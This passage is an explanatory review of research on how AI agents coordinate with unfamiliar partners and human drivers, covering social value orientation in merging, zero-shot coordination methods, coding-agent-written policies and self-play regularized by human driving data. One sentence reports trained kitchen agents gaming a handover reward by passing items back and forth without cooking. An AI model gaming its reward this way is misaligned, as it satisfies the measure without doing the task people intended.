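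At 0° the driver is *egoistic* and only the first term counts. At 45° the driver is *prosocial* and gives both rewards equal weight. At 90° the driver is purely *altruistic*. At −45° the driver is *competitive* and wants a larger reward than the other person gets.

Suppose a driver in the main lane can close or open a gap for a car trying to merge. Closing the gap is worth 10 to the driver and 2 to the merging car, while opening it is worth 7 to the driver and 9 to the merging car.

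| Angle | Utility of closing the gap | Utility of opening it | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −45° (competitive) | 5.7 | −1.4 | Closes |
| 0° (egoistic) | 10 | 7 | Closes |
| 45° (prosocial) | 8.5 | 11.3 | Opens |
| 90° (altruistic) | 2 | 9 | Opens |

Opening the gap lowers the driver's reward by 3 and raises the other car's by 7. It becomes the better choice for the driver when the tangent of the driver's angle is more than 3/7, meaning an angle above about 23°. An automated car that knows this angle can therefore predict whether the driver will open a gap.

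The car can't observe a driver's angle directly, so it has to estimate it. In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (2019), Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues use software that tests a range of candidate angles. For each one, it predicts the path that a driver with that angle would take and compares it with the path that the driver actually took. The closer the match, the more likely the angle. The software updates its estimate as the encounter unfolds and uses the latest one to predict what happens next.

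They also abandoned the leader–follower game. It suits a four-way stop, where whoever arrives first leads, but in most traffic it's unclear who is leading whom. In their model, all the drivers choose their paths at once, and the software searches for an equilibrium among those paths.

They checked the predictions against 92 recorded merges on US Highway 101. The baseline had each driver treat the others as moving obstacles that stay in their lanes. Taking its squared position error as 1, the results were:

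- **Game with egoistic drivers:** 0.947
- **Game with the best fixed angle for each driver:** 0.821
- **Game with an angle that changes during the encounter:** 0.753

Most of the 25% improvement came from the angle rather than the game. The 25% refers to squared error, so the error in distance fell by roughly 13%. That's a useful gain over a weak baseline, but the drivers were recorded and couldn't react to an automated car. Schwarting and colleagues tested their own car's driving only in simulation.

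Psychologists generally use the angle to describe a person's preferences, but it may not measure them in traffic. In one recorded merge, a driver's estimated angle started out egoistic, became more prosocial a few seconds later as a gap opened, and returned to egoistic once the other car was in. The driver's character seems unlikely to have changed twice in a few seconds, so the estimate may simply reflect what the car was doing at the time.

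The estimated angle also depends on the rewards the software assumes. If opening the gap reduced the reward of the driver in the example by 6 instead of 3, the threshold would rise from 23° to about 41°. A driver at 30° would then close the gap, and software that still assumed a reduction of 3 would classify the driver as selfish. It would give the same label to a driver who hadn't noticed the merging car. Even with the right rewards, the estimate is informative only while the two cars are affecting each other. In one of Schwarting and colleagues' simulated merges, the estimate quickly reached the true angle of 80° once the merge began, then drifted away as soon as the merge ended.

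A merging norm would explain some of this behaviour more directly. Where two queues merge in turn, a driver lets one car in and then closes up. Software that tracks only an angle will register this as a generous driver becoming selfish, and only after the gap has started to close. If it also uses the rule, it can predict that the second car won't get in. But the rule won't identify drivers who ignore it, which an angle might, so the two seem complementary. Yang and colleagues' 2026 norm study, for example, also computes an angle from changes in speed.

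### Building the angle into the car

In 2021 and 2022, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues trained simulated cars by reinforcement learning with a reward that combined each car's own progress with that of the vehicles around it, including human-driven ones. The cars had no explicit model of how human drivers would respond. They learned this by trial and error, and learned to slow down and make room for merging vehicles. More merges succeeded than with cars rewarded only for their own progress, and traffic flowed better.

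They also found that too much altruism made traffic worse, and the Carnegie Mellon project found the same with its most cooperative cars. Both projects used simulated drivers, which don't learn to take advantage of an altruistic car.

Choosing the car's angle is a different kind of problem from estimating a driver's. An estimate can be tested by how well it predicts what the driver does, but recordings of traffic can't show how much of a passenger's time a robotaxi should give up for a stranger. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that a prosocial setting may be desirable, but also that a car could become more competitive when it merges, like the merging drivers in their data, who were more competitive than the others. That's good evidence of what people do, and a car that copies them may be easier to predict, but it doesn't follow that all cars should drive that way.

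### Predicting everyone at once

Much of this work used hand-picked features and a few driver types. Current driving systems rely more on large neural networks trained on recorded traffic, and some of these networks predict the movements of all road users jointly. Joint prediction is the same idea as in the cafeteria, but the network learns from data how people make room for each other, so nobody has to specify a penalty for getting too close.

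Suppose two cars reach a narrow gap together, and each goes first half the time. Forecasting them separately gives a 25% chance that both go and a 25% chance that both wait. A joint forecast can account for their coordination by giving each car about a 50% chance of going first, with almost no chance that both go at once.

MotionLM, which Waymo researchers published in 2023, predicts road users' movements with a method borrowed from language models. It breaks each road user's path into a sequence of small standard movements, then predicts everyone's next movement from what all of them have done so far. In December 2025, Waymo described a driving system in which a single large model both forecasts other road users' behaviour and generates possible paths for the car. This largely merges prediction with planning, as Trautman's robot did.

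A network trained on recorded driving can confuse cause and effect. Human drivers often push into a gap because the driver behind has already started to hang back. After training on enough of these merges, the network will learn that pushing in and yielding go together, and may then predict that the driver behind will yield whenever its own car pushes in. Predicting one movement at a time helps, because the predicted driver can then react only to what has already happened. It won't help if the driver signaled with a nod that they would give way and the sensors missed it.

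Recordings of people driving among other people may also be a poor guide to how they treat automated cars. Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, using 50 drivers in a virtual-reality simulator. The simulator timed automated cars to reach a four-way intersection with yield signs at about the same moment as each driver. One kind of car always yielded, and another never did. The third kind was responsive, with a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers controlling when it went.

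The results tables, added up across all scenarios, show that the human went first in 76% of encounters with the yielding car, 58% with the responsive car and 5% with the car that never yielded. So even when the other car was programmed to give way, drivers let it go first about a quarter of the time.

Broaddus and colleagues fitted *response maps* to describe how people reacted moment by moment. A response map is a formula that uses the recent positions of both cars to predict how hard the driver will accelerate or brake. It uses three seconds of movement, ending half a second before the moment being predicted, to allow for reaction time. The formula is linear, so each past position gets a weight. Unlike the leader–follower model, it doesn't assume that drivers do what's best for them, or even that they have a goal.

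The maps differed for the three kinds of car. In one scenario where the automated car went first, drivers braked when the yielding or responsive car was close but accelerated behind the car that never yielded, apparently because they expected it to be out of the way soon. In another scenario, where neither side clearly had priority, drivers accelerated early with the yielding car and held back with the other two.

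These differences are plausible, but the evidence for them is fairly thin. Broaddus and colleagues compared the maps by eye and reported no significance test, and some maps were based on only six or seven runs. They also note that all 31 maps had a mean squared error below 1, against a possible maximum of 4, but a formula that always predicted zero would never have an error above 1, because acceleration ran from −1 to 1.

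The counts of who went first are harder to dismiss, and they point to a problem for any system that learns from its own encounters. If a company trains its forecasts on a fleet that nearly always yields and then makes the cars more assertive, the forecasts will still describe how people behaved around the cars before the update. They could be wrong as soon as the update takes effect.

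## Training an agent for partners it has never met

An agent can need millions of attempts to learn a task from scratch by trial and error, far more than people would sit through. Researchers therefore often have it practise in simulation with copies of itself, a method called *self-play*. This has produced superhuman Go players and some capable driving policies. In Go, a strategy that beats a strong copy of the agent will usually beat a stranger too. In a cooperative task, however, two copies can settle on conventions that work perfectly between them but that no one else understands.

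*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a signalling game. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and picks a letter from A to D. Bob sees the letter and either guesses the number, scoring +1 if right and −1 if wrong, or passes and scores 0. Bob then learns the true number. A pair that trains together might settle on A for 1, B for 2, C for 3 and D for 4, and score 16.

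There are 24 such codes, all equally good. If Bob meets an Alice from another training run, her code could be any of them, and on average it will agree with his on one number in four. Bob's guesses then earn 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 points a round, or −8 over the game, so he would do better never to guess.

A Bob that adapted could do far better. It could pass whenever Alice used a new letter, remember the number that came up, and work out the last pairing by elimination. This would use up about three rounds and give a score of about 13. But self-play gives Bob little reason to learn this, because the copy it practises with already shares its code.

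*Cross-play* measures how much private codes hurt. Researchers run the same training several times, changing only the random numbers that start it off, and then pair agents from different runs. For two runs A and B, the cross-play score is the average of the scores from pairing A's first player with B's second and B's first player with A's second. The goal is *zero-shot coordination*, which means working well with a new partner without practicing together first.

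Agents can score much lower in cross-play than in self-play. In one task from *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), four agents start on the central square of a small grid and have to reach four different destinations. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 990 with their training partners but 77 in cross-play. There are 24 ways to assign the destinations, and agents from different runs had learned different assignments.

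Most of this research uses cooperative games with a shared score. In Overcooked, two cooks in a cramped kitchen make and deliver soups, so they have to divide the work and keep out of each other's way. A newer version, Overcooked V2, limits what each cook can see and often shows the recipe to only one of them. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own. They use a limited supply of hints to help each other play the cards in order, and the maximum score is 25 points. In Yokai, players peek at face-down cards and move them to group the colours. They can't talk, so each has to work out what the other's moves reveal.

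### Removing the arbitrary choices

Hu and colleagues introduced *Other-Play* in 2020 to stop private codes from forming. Designers list the game's *symmetries*, which are ways of relabelling it that change nothing important, such as swapping two colours in Hanabi. During training, the software shuffles those labels at random for one of the two copies, so a code that depends on the labels no longer helps.

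In Hu and colleagues' example, two players each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they pick the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine. Two agents trained separately this way would match one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. Other-Play treats the nine as interchangeable, so its agent picks the tenth and gets 0.9 with any partner trained the same way.

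Designers have to know the symmetries in advance, and Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* that these can be hard to identify. A more basic problem for an agent that has to live among people is that conventions are arbitrary choices, which Other-Play removes. On an empty pavement, an Other-Play agent has no reason to prefer left or right, even if everyone in that town keeps left.

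Cross-play tests usually pair agents trained with the same version of a method, whereas two real strangers would each write their own version. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) built 22 versions of Other-Play that differed in technical details, and kept the 11 that played Yokai competently. Agents scored about the same with partners from their own version (4.89) as with partners from other versions (4.85). Testing within one version therefore looks reasonable for Other-Play in Yokai, although a single team wrote all the versions and chose which details to vary.

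*Off-Belief Learning*, from 2021, trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if a fixed reference player had made them. At the lowest level, the reference player moves at random, so a hint that a card is red means only that the card is red, and can't come to mean "throw away your oldest card". Each higher level repeats the training with the previous level's agent as the reference player. The agent can then infer some things beyond a hint's literal meaning, and separate training runs should produce the same inferences.

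The method needs a simulator that can replay imagined histories, and each level requires another round of training. In the results that Chirra and colleagues collected, the method's fourth-level agents did very well in Hanabi, scoring 24.1 in self-play and 23.8 in cross-play, but they scored only 4.5 and 2.8 in the nine-card version of Yokai.

### Practising with varied partners and places

Another approach is to have the agent practise with many different partners, because strangers have different habits. Carroll and colleagues, who introduced Overcooked as a research test in 2019, built an artificial partner by imitating recorded human play and trained an agent alongside it. This agent did better with real people than agents trained through self-play, which had learned to play as if their partners were as skilled as themselves.

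Strouse and colleagues got a similar benefit in 2021 without any human data. Their method, *Fictitious Co-Play*, trains several self-play agents from different starting points and saves a copy of each at the beginning, middle and end of training. A new agent then trains with the frozen copies, and the half-trained ones stand in for clumsy or inexperienced people. When paired with people in Overcooked, the new agent scored higher than both self-play agents and an agent trained by Carroll and colleagues' method. People also preferred playing with it.

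This kind of practice lowers peak performance. In an Overcooked kitchen called Counter Circuit, Kang and colleagues found that ordinary self-play scored 158 with its own copies and 32 in cross-play, while Fictitious Co-Play scored 103 and 107. Fictitious Co-Play can also fail outright, as in one Overcooked V2 kitchen, where it scored 22 with its own copies and 1 in cross-play. The gap was smaller than self-play's only because both scores were so low.

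No set of training partners can include every kind of partner, and enlarging the set can make an agent less adaptable. In Ni and colleagues' signalling game, a single agent trained with a growing pool of partners stopped adapting to each one and settled into one style that worked passably with most of them. The researchers got better results by sorting the partners into groups and training a specialist agent for each group. During play, the system inferred what its partner was trying to do and switched to the best-fitting specialist.

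Kang and colleagues made their practice partners more varied by penalising them for entering chosen states of the game, such as standing on a particular square. A partner that has to avoid one route finds another, and the main agent learns to work with both. In the four-destination task, this raised the cross-play score from 77 to 957. In Counter Circuit, the cross-play score reached 168, well below the self-play score of 246.

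Training partners can also vary in the ways people do. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) gave theirs slow reactions and imperfect eyesight. The task was to land a spacecraft, with one partner running the main engine and the other the side thrusters. When flying alone, people pressed the side thrusters about 0.9 times a second, the constrained agents 1.6 times and ordinary agents 6.1 times. The constrained agents played more like people, though this comparison came from an informal pilot study with 20 participants. But agents trained with the constrained partners did no better with unfamiliar artificial partners than agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play.

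In 2025, Jha and colleagues varied the kitchens instead, training self-play agents on many computer-generated layouts so that no single memorised routine would work in all of them. The agents also coordinated better with new partners. The method depends on designers being able to generate environments at will. Kang and colleagues found a more modest benefit in the Counter Circuit layout, where agents scored 52 in cross-play after training for a hundred times as many steps as ordinary self-play agents.

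Training an agent in varied places doesn't fully replace training it with varied partners. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a simple game in which two agents earn points by meeting at either of two goals and staying there. Agents trained across layouts coped with new goal positions but lost points with new partners. When both the positions and the partners were new, they scored about half as much as an agent that had trained with varied partners in varied layouts.

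Zhang and colleagues' agent was also trained to predict the state of the game a moment later, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner. Its network came to encode information about the partner's skill, and its behaviour changed accordingly. At one point in an Overcooked kitchen, it put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was well trained, relying on the partner to add another. With a poorly trained partner, it tended to use a different pot, where that onion would complete a soup.

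### Coding agents that write the policy

All these methods train a neural network for one particular task. A language model can instead write the policy as an ordinary computer program. Hayler and colleagues (2026) found that in early attempts, programs written by models such as GPT-5.2 coordinated poorly even in simple tasks. The models wrote each program in one pass, without running it.

Chirra and colleagues went back to the idea in November 2026 with newer models and *coding agents*, which pair a language model with tools for writing, running and revising code. Each run went as follows:

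1. The coding agent received the rules of the game and an instruction to write a program that would work with partners written independently.
2. It had up to two hours to write programs, test them against copies of themselves and revise them. It had no internet access and never saw a program from another run.
3. It chose the program it thought most likely to work with strangers.
4. The researchers paired the programs from six separate runs, with 1,024 games per pairing. The language model took no part in these games.

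Each run used differently worded instructions so that the programs couldn't match merely because the prompts did. The table gives the self-play score, then the cross-play score.

| Method | Overcooked V2, demonstration kitchen | Overcooked V2, signalling kitchen | Yokai, nine cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 172 → 36 | 145 → −81 | 7.5 → 1.6 |
| Other-Play | 149 → 47 | 121 → −3 | 6.6 → 4.8 |
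| Fictitious Co-Play | 22 → 1 | 35 → 6 | not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | 198 → 191 | 161 → 155 | 7.5 → 7.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 → 196 | 174 → 172 | 7.0 → 7.0 |

In the demonstration kitchen, only one cook knows the recipe, but the other can work it out by watching which ingredients go into the pot. In the signalling kitchen, the cooks must invent a signal during the game and use the result of each delivery to check that they have understood each other. The cooks lose 20 points for a wrong soup, so they can end up with a negative score if they misread each other.

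Programs by the four main models had higher cross-play scores than every earlier method in all six kitchens, but some scored lower than they did in self-play. In a larger signalling kitchen, GPT-6 Astra's programs fell from 214 in self-play to 177 in cross-play, and Claude Opus 5's fell from 209 to 120. The Yokai results in the table come from a version where players can always recall the cards they have seen. In a version where players could forget them, Other-Play scored zero even in self-play, while Fable's programs scored 6.9 in cross-play and Astra's scored 6.5. Pairs of people averaged 5.7, but over only 25 games. With 16 cards, agents trained by ordinary self-play learned nothing useful, while both models' programs scored 8.0 in cross-play.

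Much of the improvement over the earlier failures seems to come from the models themselves. Astra's first draft of its program, written without testing, beat the best trained network in nine of ten environments. Testing and revising raised cross-play above the first draft in all 30 comparisons across three models. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna had the same tools but still fell from 67 to 4 in the larger signalling kitchen.

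The instruction to expect strangers also mattered. When Chirra and colleagues asked only for the highest self-play score, the more capable models produced a larger gap between self-play and cross-play because they were better at finding private codes. So the agents told to expect strangers were choosing programs that would work with strangers, even though the only feedback on those programs came from self-play.

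The models might have remembered solutions from their training text, so Chirra and colleagues asked them about the benchmark. Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens. The Claude models named all six, but no model could redraw one exactly. The researchers also designed two new kitchens. In the first, Astra's programs scored 74 with a copy of themselves and 66 with an unfamiliar partner, while agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 90 and 31.

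Memorised answers therefore can't explain most of the result, but a shared background probably explains some of it. Programs by OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable worked well together, and both models were trained on a lot of the same human writing. That shared training may lead both to the same obvious solution, much as people in Chater's box game all mark the banana. If so, the programs have an advantage over a network trained from scratch when they work with people, who share some of that background.

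### Compatible with each other, but not with people

If agents from separate runs of the same training method can't cooperate with each other, they are unlikely to work well with a stranger. Good cross-play is therefore necessary, but Hanabi shows why it isn't sufficient. Chirra and colleagues tested Hanabi policies with two kinds of stand-in for human players. One was a pair of bots trained on more than 147,000 games between people. The other was the Will-Hanabi bot, a program from the Hanabi community that follows the *H-group conventions*, a published set of rules for what hints mean. Many players agree to use these rules before a game.

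| Policy | Self-play | Cross-play | With bots trained on human games | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Self-play with extra randomness | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-Belief Learning (level 4) | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Fable 5.1's programs | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Fable 5.1's programs, given the conventions | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
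| Network guided by those programs | 24.3 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

The method in the second row adds randomness to self-play, which discourages arbitrary codes. Separate runs then cooperated almost perfectly, so ranking the methods by cross-play alone would put this one first. But the runs scored less than half as well with the human-trained bots as with each other, and if anything slightly worse than ordinary self-play did with those bots. They had all arrived at the same way of playing, which was different from the way people play.

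The last two rows show what explicit conventions add. A written description of the H-group rules raised Fable's score with the Will-Hanabi bot from 14.9 to 20.3, close to the 21.1 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. The description didn't help with the bots trained on human games, whose habits may fit the written rules less closely. An explicit convention helps a lot with a partner who follows it, but an agent still has to find out whether its partner does.

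Programs were weaker than networks at keeping track of a long game, so Chirra and colleagues combined the two. They trained a network by self-play but added a small penalty for departing from the program's choices. The hybrid played nearly as well as a network trained by self-play alone, and it did better with both kinds of bot than either that network or the program did. When Astra's programs guided the network, the scores were slightly higher, at 21.8 and 22.0.

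But unlike people, bots don't misread the rules from fatigue or change their minds about a partner. Chirra and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in real settings.

### Tests with real people

Several other groups did recruit people in 2026, and two of them went beyond the usual setup of one person and one agent in full view of each other.

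In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied a burrito-making game in which each player sees only the nearby squares. Their agent keeps a running estimate of where an unseen partner is and what that partner will probably do next. With unfamiliar bots in an open kitchen, it scored 249, compared with 166 for the best rival. The estimate helped most with partners who were out of sight most often. A car has a similar problem when it has just lost sight of a pedestrian behind a van.

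In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) put two people and one agent in the same kitchen. They rewarded agents in training for actions that made a teammate more likely to do something useful next. Rewarding handovers directly had backfired, because agents could collect the reward by passing things back and forth without cooking anything.

| Study | People | Setting | Result for the study's own agent |
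|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | Two Overcooked kitchens, one person and one agent | Highest score of six agents; people rated it the most adaptable |
| Kang and colleagues | 40 | Five Overcooked kitchens, one person and one agent | Highest score in all five; fewest collisions per delivery |
| Yang, Jeong and colleagues | 66 | Burrito game with a limited view | Highest score of three agents; most often ranked first |
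| Sheng and Paleja | 30 | Overcooked with two people and one agent | Better team performance than rival agents |

These study designs are reasonable. Kang and colleagues, for example, hid which method produced each agent and balanced the order in which people met the agents. But each team tested its own method, and the tasks and rival methods differ too much to say which is best overall. None of the four teams tested the programs that Chirra and colleagues' coding agents wrote, so nobody yet knows whether those programs would still outperform their rivals when paired with people.

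In Kang and colleagues' and Zhang and colleagues' studies, the agent that did best in cross-play also did best with people. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that cross-play ranks the other methods correctly, and the Hanabi results suggest that it sometimes won't. Simmons and colleagues note that researchers rarely test this directly. When they published their plan, they had designed but not yet run a study in which 100 people would each play alone and with four types of agent, so that they could compare the human ranking with the cross-play ranking.

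Partners in these games also shared one score, so nobody could gain at the expense of an accommodating agent, whereas pedestrians can gain at the expense of a car that always stops. Training an agent for unfamiliar partners helps it cope with habits it doesn't know, but doesn't resolve the conflict over who goes first.

A single short game may also miss how people change as they get used to a partner. In the Overcooked experiments in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people improved from round to round as they worked out a shared strategy, while human-AI pairs stayed at about the same level. People paired with an AI agent tended to take over delivering the dishes and leave the onions to the agent, but this made no visible difference to the score.

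## Using records of human behaviour to settle on human conventions

Agents that learn to drive only by practising with each other will, about half the time, settle on the wrong side of the road for the town where they are later used. More training won't help, because in training they already reach their destinations without crashing.

An agent can learn which side of the road people drive on by briefly watching local traffic. Suppose it starts with even odds between the two sides, and at any moment 90% of local drivers are on the customary one, while the rest are overtaking or turning. Seeing one car on the left raises the probability that people keep left to 90%, and seeing a second raises it to almost 99%. Two cars are too little data to learn to drive from, but they are enough to choose between two ways of driving that the agent can work out for itself.

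### Practice plus a few observations

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, turned this idea into a training method. The agent practises with other learning agents in simulation as usual, but it also gets credit for matching what members of the existing group did in a few recorded situations. In effect, training maximises

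expected reward + λ × sum of log π(recorded action | recorded situation)

Here π is the probability that the agent takes the recorded action, and λ sets how much the records count. The logarithm of π is 0 when the agent is certain to do what the locals did, −0.7 when the probability is 50%, and −4.6 when it is 1%.

They tried this on a traffic game in which ten agents move around a grid, earning 1 point for each destination they reach and losing 5 for hitting each other. Over 20 training runs, some groups came to drive on the left and others on the right, and an agent that was moved into a group with the opposite habit did badly. With 20 observations, two for each of the ten drivers, a new agent learned which side to drive on in the group it was joining. An agent that only imitated those 20 observations, without any practice, didn't become a competent driver.

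In a second game, a speaker uses one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to go to, which allows 6,840 different codes (20 × 19 × 18). Imitation alone was enough for the speaker, who only has to learn three symbols, but it failed badly for the listener, who also has to learn to steer. Adding practice to imitation fixed this with relatively few observations.

Records can also lead agents to a convention that self-play alone would miss. In a hunting game, an agent can collect plants worth 1 point each, or two agents can step on a stag together for 5 points each. Going for the stag alone earns nothing, so agents give up on it early in training, while their partners are still clumsy. Self-play alone never produced joint hunting, but self-play combined with a moderate number of observations of successful hunters often did. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social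 Conventions* (2020) describes this as enlarging the convention's "basin of attraction", the set of starting points from which training leads to it.

The method assumes that the group already has a stable convention and that nobody gains by breaking it. All the partners in these tests were trained agents that met this condition. People at a kerb may not meet it, and Lerer and Peysakhovich left conflicts of interest to later work.

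### Why imitation drifts

The most direct way to use records is *behavioural cloning*, the simplest form of imitation learning. A clone can score well in an open-loop test, which compares its actions with the recorded human's, and still drive badly. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained a clone on 30 minutes of driving until it matched the human's action 97–99% of the time. When the clone drove, it reached its goal only about half the time, even in the scenes it had trained on.

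A scene in their simulator involves up to 80 decisions. At 98% accuracy, the chance of getting all 80 right is about 20%. Most single errors are harmless, but each one changes the situation the car faces next. If the car drifts half a metre towards the kerb, it is in a position good drivers are seldom in, so the records contain few examples of how to steer back. Its next action is then less reliable and may take it further off course.

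Drift doesn't explain all of these failures. The researchers had to reconstruct the drivers' steering and acceleration from recorded positions, and even when they replayed those actions, cars went off the road more than 12% of the time.

More data reduces drift by covering more situations. Letting the clone drive in simulation during training and correcting it back towards the recorded path also reduces drift.

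### Inferring what drivers want

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Sadigh used to model drivers, is a way to infer people's goals from their behaviour. Koev (2026) states the basic condition in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*: under the inferred reward, the recorded drivers must do at least as well, on average, as they would with any other policy. Infinitely many rewards satisfy this condition, including one that is zero everywhere and so makes all driving equally good.

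A common way to narrow these down is to assume that people usually, but not always, choose the better option. The software treats the probability of a path as proportional to *e* raised to its total reward, so a path with a total reward of 2 is about 2.7 times as likely as a path with a total reward of 1. It then searches for the reward that makes the recorded paths most probable.

Learning what drivers want can help with drift. An agent that has learned that drivers want to stay clear of the kerb can steer back from a position that appears in no recording. But knowing what people want doesn't always reveal their conventions. British and American drivers want much the same things but drive on opposite sides of the road. If the software considers only speed and distance from other cars, it will rate both sides equally. It can learn which side people use only if its designers include position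 on the road among the things a driver might care about.

Drivers also differ from one another. Koev explains that when a dataset mixes calm and aggressive drivers, the inferred reward tends to average the two styles or arbitrarily favour one. Koev has the designer choose a social angle, similar to social value orientation, and favour rewards that fit it. This steered the agent's behaviour in two grid worlds and a simulated intersection, but the demonstrations came from artificial drivers with known styles.

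### Self-play with a penalty for straying

Cornelisse and Vinitsky combined imitation with practice. They kept their 30-minute clone as a reference, then trained a new agent by self-play with a penalty for departing from what the clone would do. Training minimises

(1 − λ) × self-play loss + λ × D

The self-play loss falls as the agent learns to earn more reward. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the agent's choices are from the clone's:

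D = sum over all actions of human(a) × log[human(a) / agent(a)]

Here human(a) is the clone's probability of taking action *a*, and agent(a) is the agent's. Suppose the clone keeps right 90% of the time and left 10%. If the agent does the same, *D* is 0. If it keeps right half the time, *D* is 0.37, and if it keeps right only 10% of the time, *D* is 1.76.

Setting λ to 0 gives plain self-play, and setting it to 1 gives pure imitation. Cornelisse and Vinitsky highlight results with λ at 0.06. Such a small weight can be enough because even a tiny penalty decides between left and right when both earn the same reward. But if the clone is about to steer into a ditch, the agent loses only about 0.1 (0.06 × 1.76) by not following it for that decision, whereas driving into the ditch would lose it the whole point for reaching its goal.

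Lerer and Peysakhovich's method compares the agent with people only in the recorded situations. This penalty applies in every situation the agent reaches through its own driving, so it guides the agent in many more places, although the clone's predictions may be guesses in some of them.

The table shows results from 10,000 scenes that the agents hadn't trained on. The other road users were either copies of the agent or replays of recorded humans.

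| Policy | Reached goal among copies | Reached goal among replayed humans | Collided with replayed humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 49% | 44% | 14% |
| Self-play | 86% | 67% | 27% |
| Self-play with penalty | 87% | 76% | 15% |

The penalty nearly halved collisions when the agent drove among replayed humans, but made almost no difference when it drove among copies of itself. The remaining 15% collision rate with replayed humans is still far too high, though some of those collisions were probably unavoidable because a replayed driver can't brake or move over in response to the agent.

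### More practice, not more records

Later, *SPACeR* (2025) replaced the small clone with a large model trained on human driving. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, kept the small clone but greatly increased the practice, to 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. They gave the agent 1 point for reaching its goal, took away 1 for a collision or leaving the road, and set λ to 0.075. They compared it with SMART, an imitation model that had also received closed-loop correction.

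| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions with replayed humans |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 2.1% |
| Self-play with penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% |
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% |
| Imitation | 30 hours | 3.3% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% |

Half an hour of recorded human driving cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds compared with plain self-play. The remaining collisions were also milder, with 2% involving a change in speed above 15mph, down from 23%. But the agent left the road more often (1.4% of the time, up from 0.6%), so the share of scenes it completed without mishap hardly changed, at 96.8% compared with 96.7% for plain self-play.

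Much of what the agent learned from people was to drive more patiently. It took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 for the plain self-play agent. It also left more room and cut in less. The recordings supplied each car's starting point and destination, which probably determined which side of the road to drive on in most scenes before any human driving data was used.

*TerraZero* (2026) objects that this kind of penalty ties an agent to the recorded behaviour and keeps it from exploring further. The tie seems loose when the weight is this small. The 30-minute clone completed only 37% of scenes cleanly among replayed humans, while the agent trained to stay near it completed 97%.

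A bigger doubt is that an agent can evidently score well on this test by adapting to partners who never react. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained agents directly against replayed humans, at-fault collisions fell to 0.2–0.3%, lower than any figure in the table, but those agents did worse among copies of themselves. In the 200 scenes where paths crossed most, at-fault collisions rose to 2.1–2.8% for the penalised agents trained on the most scenes, similar to the 2.7% for imitation with the full 52 days of data.

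### Learning to drive with no human records

The best case against needing human data is *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025). The Apple team built a fast simulator, Gigaflow, and used it to train a driving policy entirely by self-play. Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one eight-processor machine. The policy then beat the previous best result on three benchmarks without training on any of them.

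| Benchmark | Previous best | Gigaflow policy | What controlled the other cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA (average of three tests) | 88.3 | 94.7 | Fixed rules and scripted events |
| nuPlan | 92.2 | 93.8 | A car-following formula |
| Waymax | 94.3 at most | 99.2 | A car-following formula, along recorded paths |

In a separate test, the policy drove among copies of itself and averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. It also learned to take turns merging without being programmed to. So useful customs can emerge from practice alone, at least where they help traffic as a whole to keep moving.

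Other customs were built into the simulator. The map gave each agent the direction of every lane, and the reward penalised driving against that direction, straying from the lane centre and crossing a stop line on red. The policy could handle nuPlan, which includes driving on both the left and the right, probably because it could read the correct side from the map. This is a sensible way to build a car, but it means people had already made the arbitrary choice of side.

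The benchmarks hardly test negotiation with people either. The car-following formula speeds a car up to its preferred speed and slows it as the gap ahead shrinks. It has no term for whose turn it is, so when a car pushes in, the one behind may just brake. *CaRL* (2025) scored 93.1 on the same nuPlan test with a thousandth of the data and no self-play, which suggests that a high score there doesn't depend on learning to deal with other drivers. The 3 million kilometres were driven among copies of the policy, which share any habits peculiar to it.

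Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, show that policies may not learn a custom that the reward leaves out. They trained policies in a similar way on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with no reward for giving way at the stop lines on side roads. In 63 staged meetings between a car on a main road and a car on a side road, there were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time. Hiding the stop lines changed which car yielded in only one case.

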